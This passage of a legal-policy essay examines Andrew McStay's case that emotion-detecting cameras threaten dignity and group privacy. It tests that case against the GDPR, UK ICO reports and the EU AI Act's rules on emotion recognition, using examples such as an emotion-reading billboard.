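McStay uses "dignity" to mean that people's experience has worth in itself and that others should not appropriate it. He cites Wojciech Wiewiórowski of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Wiewiórowski wrote in 2019 that turning the face into an object for automated measurement "touches the right to human dignity". McStay also borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's point that the "my" in "my data" is unlike the "my" in "my car", because intimate information is part of who someone is. On this view, a company that takes such information does more than use someone's property without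 paying.

His best example comes from the legal scholar Orla Lynskey, who compared data protection law with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life. Article 8 plainly applies to an intrusive strip-search, which data protection law barely covers. The search is a serious invasion of privacy even if the officer writes nothing down.

This shows that privacy can be at stake without any data, but not that measuring a frown invades privacy. A strip-search forces someone to expose what they have chosen to cover, while a passer-by's face is already visible to everyone on the street. Timothy Pitt-Payne made a similar point with his comparison to street fundraisers, and McStay does not return to it in the 2020 article.

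One answer is that someone who notices a fundraiser sizing them up can look away or cross the road, but they can't avoid a camera they don't know about. A company can also put cameras on a thousand streets without hiring anyone to stand there. In his 2016 article, McStay wrote that emotion detection might change how people relate to public places, and that passers-by get no clear reward for their data, unlike web users, who get free content. These are good reasons for a rule against hidden cameras, but weaker reasons for restricting a clearly marked camera that people can easily avoid. A fundraiser may also remember a face, whereas the Bahio billboard kept no pictures.

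McStay treats dignity as largely a matter of self-determination, so he thinks opt-in consent protects it. Someone who believed that companies should never treat feelings as raw material would want a ban even if people consented.

### Groups

Floridi also argues that a group can have a right to privacy as a group. He compares the targets of profiling to fish: "There are very few Moby-Dicks. Most of us are sardines." A sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the fishermen want the whole shoal, so in his view protecting individuals requires protecting the group.

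McStay applies this to commuters. A station's daily passengers become a group once a system records how they typically react, and the operator can then treat them differently from commuters elsewhere. Suppose the system finds that passengers on one line are tense at 8 a.m., and an advertiser fills the platform with offers of high-interest loans. Every passenger, tense or cheerful, sees the adverts because of the group's average reaction, even if the system never holds personal data about any of them. McStay finds a parallel in Sandra Wachter's work on online advertising, where a company can target people for their apparent "affinity" with a group without establishing that they belong to it.

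A group of this kind cannot easily exercise a right, because an algorithm created it, its members do not know they belong to it, and nobody can speak for them in court. McStay's answer comes from Brent Mittelstadt, who wrote in 2017 that others can make an educated guess about what the group would value if its members could meet and act together.

A regulator would probably have to make that guess, and McStay's survey suggests it would be difficult. Respondents were split over the emotion-reading billboard, and the passengers on a commuter train would include people with both views. Mittelstadt was also mainly concerned with discrimination against groups. A regulator can more easily guess that people would not want to pay more because of where they live than what they think of an advert that changes its picture.

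The first two premises are also less closely connected than McStay suggests. He writes that privacy as dignity does not depend on identification and "as a result" may extend to groups. But an insult to an unnamed person is still an insult to that person, so the absence of a name does not show that a group has suffered anything. Opt-in consent, his preferred remedy, raises another problem because it lets each person decide individually. If the right belongs to the group, it is unclear how one commuter's agreement could waive it for the rest.

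Lawmakers could avoid these problems by restricting a practice without deciding who holds the right. Limits on air pollution, for example, protect a neighbourhood whether or not the neighbourhood has rights of its own. Floridi's comparison also supports this approach, since the shoal is protected in order to save the individual sardines.

### The limits of data protection law

The third premise is correct as a general statement about the GDPR. But McStay also says that people who object to emotion detection have "no current remedy in UK or European law", which is too strong. Article 8 was already in force, although it binds governments directly and people can rely on it against companies only through other law. McStay also cites, in a footnote, Damian Clifford's argument that EU rules on unfair commercial practices could restrict technologies that unduly influence consumers. Nobody had tested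 these routes against a billboard, so it would be fairer to call the remedies uncertain.

Regulators can also restrict emotion AI without applying data protection law's strictest conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices. The Hungarian regulator did not explicitly classify the recordings as biometric data under Article 9. It applied the ordinary rules, found several breaches and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. However, the bank's customers and staff were identifiable, so the case does not show that these rules would protect an anonymous passer-by.

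McStay proposes to extend protection through Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets member states add conditions on the processing of genetic, biometric and health data. Article 9(4) does not cover the systems he is worried about, because soft biometrics, as he defines them, do not allow the unique identification that the GDPR requires of biometric data. Emotion data might sometimes count as health data, for instance if a system looked for signs of depression, but health data must also be personal data. A government could still legislate on emotion data that identifies nobody, but its power to do so would not come from Article 9(4).

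France's use of the provision illustrates the limitation, because its rules concern hard biometrics, in this case systems that check workers' identities before giving them access to buildings or computers. The rules list the biometric data that employers may collect from workers and set how long they may keep it, according to the ICO's *Biometrics* (2022). Employers must also carry out an impact assessment and update it at least every three years.

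The same report casts some doubt on McStay's assumption that no other jurisdiction is likely to be better prepared than the EU. According to the report, Chinese and Brazilian law both treat all biometric data as sensitive. Chinese law includes data used only to classify people, the report adds, while Brazilian law does not define biometric data. Both countries' laws may therefore apply strict conditions to some emotion data that fall outside Article 9. But they cover only personal data, so they leave the same gap for systems that identify nobody.

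### The UK regulator and later policy

The ICO published that report in October 2022 with a companion on future uses, also called *Biometrics* (2022), which described the gap more precisely than McStay had. It distinguished three situations:

- An organisation uses data from someone's body to identify them. The strict conditions of Article 9 apply.
- The data could identify someone, but the organisation only uses them to classify people. The data are biometric and personal, so the ordinary rules apply but the strict conditions generally do not.
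- The data cannot identify anyone when the organisation first processes them. They are not biometric data in law, although links to other data might later reveal who someone is.

The last of these is the gap McStay identified. The ICO warned that data outside the strict conditions could still cause substantial harm, including discrimination, distress and loss of autonomy. It also thought that people might not understand the risks of emotional AI because the law did not classify the data as sensitive.

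In a public warning the same month, the ICO threatened to investigate organisations that used emotion analysis irresponsibly. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the office had yet to see any emotion AI develop in a way that met data protection requirements. He was mostly concerned about inaccurate judgements and discrimination. The warning could not protect people from uses of emotion data that fall outside data protection law, because the ICO can enforce that law only where it applies. The office promised guidance on biometrics by spring 2023, but its guidance on biometric recognition does not cover systems that only classify people.

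There is little evidence that the ICO's analysis came from McStay's article. The report on future uses cites the article in a footnote to its statement that campaigners and academics expected significant commercial activity in emotional AI, but not for the legal gap. The ICO had also considered the matter years before the article appeared. In 2015 three of its staff, who were helping to write the interview questions, agreed that it was "not unreasonable" to consider emotion data a new class of data, as McStay reported in 2016.

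REF 2021's *Emotional AI*, Bangor University's submission to a national assessment of research, lists the 2020 article among the research that influenced policy and says that McStay had been invited to join an academic advisory group at the ICO. Universities write these submissions to present their work favourably, and this one covers research only up to July 2020, four months after the article appeared. Much of the influence it describes must therefore come from his earlier work. Bangor University's *Andrew McStay*, his staff profile, says he also advises the media regulator Ofcom and Canada's privacy commissioner. He clearly had access to regulators, but they may also have influenced his ideas.

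In a UK report on policing, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, has since proposed changing the legal definition. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Biometrics Bitesize* (2024), the centre called the focus on unique identification outdated and recommended a new category, "biometrics-based data", which would include data used to infer emotions or classify people. This would fix the problem with Article 9(4) in a UK setting, but it would help the passer-by only if the new category also covered data that isn't personal. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition, and asked whether it should also cover technology that infers people's emotions or actions. Most of McStay's examples, however, are commercial.

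### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, explicitly regulates emotion recognition. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This definition is narrower than McStay's idea of emotional AI because it excludes systems that infer feelings from written text alone.

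Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data almost as the GDPR does, but does not require unique identification. Personal data can therefore count as biometric under the Act even if the software processing them could never recognise anyone.

The European Commission confirms this reading in a footnote to its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14 of the Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's concept, which might bring back the requirement of unique identification and exclude many emotion recognition systems. The Commission's reading is more convincing. In 2022 the ICO noted that the draft Act still used the GDPR's definition, so legislators changed the wording later, and the change would have little purpose if the old requirement still applied. However, the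 guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the ban by citing doubts about the science and the unequal power between employers and workers, or schools and students. A call centre may not monitor its employees for anger, but the ban does not stop it monitoring its customers. If Realeyes and Mothercare tracked emotions in an EU shop today, the ban would protect the shop assistants but not the shoppers.

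This partly supports McStay's first premise. Recital 44 of the Act recognises that emotion recognition can intrude on people's rights, and the guidelines mention dignity as well as privacy and freedom of thought. But the ban depends on where people are and who has power over them, whereas McStay's argument from dignity would apply equally in the street. The guidelines' chapter on emotion recognition cites the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues but not McStay.

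The Act gives his second premise less support, because the definition refers to the emotions of "natural persons". According to the guidelines, a crowd-control system that analyses the general noise and mood at a place falls outside the ban because it does not infer any particular person's emotions. A system that counts angry faces does infer individuals' emotions, although the ban would not normally apply to it outside work or education. The Act's treatment of a system therefore depends on how the software reaches its result, but a group that the operator treats differently may not care whether the operator measured faces or noise.

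Emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk, so developers and operators must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments postponed the requirements for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

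Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act has required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The notice does not have to explain the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out.

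### A billboard that stores no images

If an agency put up the Bahio billboard today, in Paris instead of London, the workplace ban would not apply to passers-by. The Commission's guidelines list "intelligent billboards" among the commercial uses that the ban does not cover. A separate ban on harmful manipulation applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which a coffee advert is unlikely to do.

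The agency might try to avoid the definition by relabelling its categories. Under the guidelines, observing a smile is not emotion recognition, for example when a broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile. It becomes emotion recognition if the system uses the smile to infer a feeling. Bahio removed the parts of the advert that failed to please people, so it used smiles as evidence of pleasure, whatever its designers called them.

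The harder issue is whether the billboard processes personal data. It has to capture each face to measure it, even if it deletes the picture immediately. If this brief capture counts as processing personal data, both the GDPR and the AI Act apply; otherwise neither does, because the AI Act's definition of biometric data also requires personal data. The table compares this billboard with two others.

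| Billboard | GDPR's ordinary rules | GDPR's strict conditions for biometric data | AI Act's duty to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises returning viewers and reads their moods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads each face and keeps no image, if the brief capture counts as personal data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads each face and keeps no image, if the brief capture does not count | No | No | No |
| Measures only the noise of the crowd | No | No | No |

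The Commission seems to assume that the brief capture counts, since its guidelines describe emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, with no exception for systems that delete their pictures. The ICO's 2021 opinion on facial recognition supports the same view for software that builds a template of the face. So the gap is probably smaller than McStay thought for cameras that read individual faces, though it remains for systems that measure only the crowd.

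Even where the AI Act applies, passers-by get less from it than McStay wanted. The agency would have to put up a notice, which would end the use of hidden cameras, as his workshop recommended, but Article 50(3) does not require consent. According to Addleshaw Goddard, people must be informed at the latest when they are first exposed to the system, so a sign beside the screen might be enough even if the camera has measured their faces by the time they read it. The Act would not protect people in London, where the original billboard stood, because the UK is outside the EU.

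A proposed change to the GDPR, separate from the amendments to the AI Act, could widen the gap again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that information should not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by any means it was reasonably likely to use. The change would help an advertiser argue that a face it detects for a fraction of a second and cannot link to a name is not personal data. Regulators could reply that the software still singles people out. If the advertiser won that argument, it would also escape the AI Act's duty to put up a notice, because the Act takes its definition of personal data from the GDPR.
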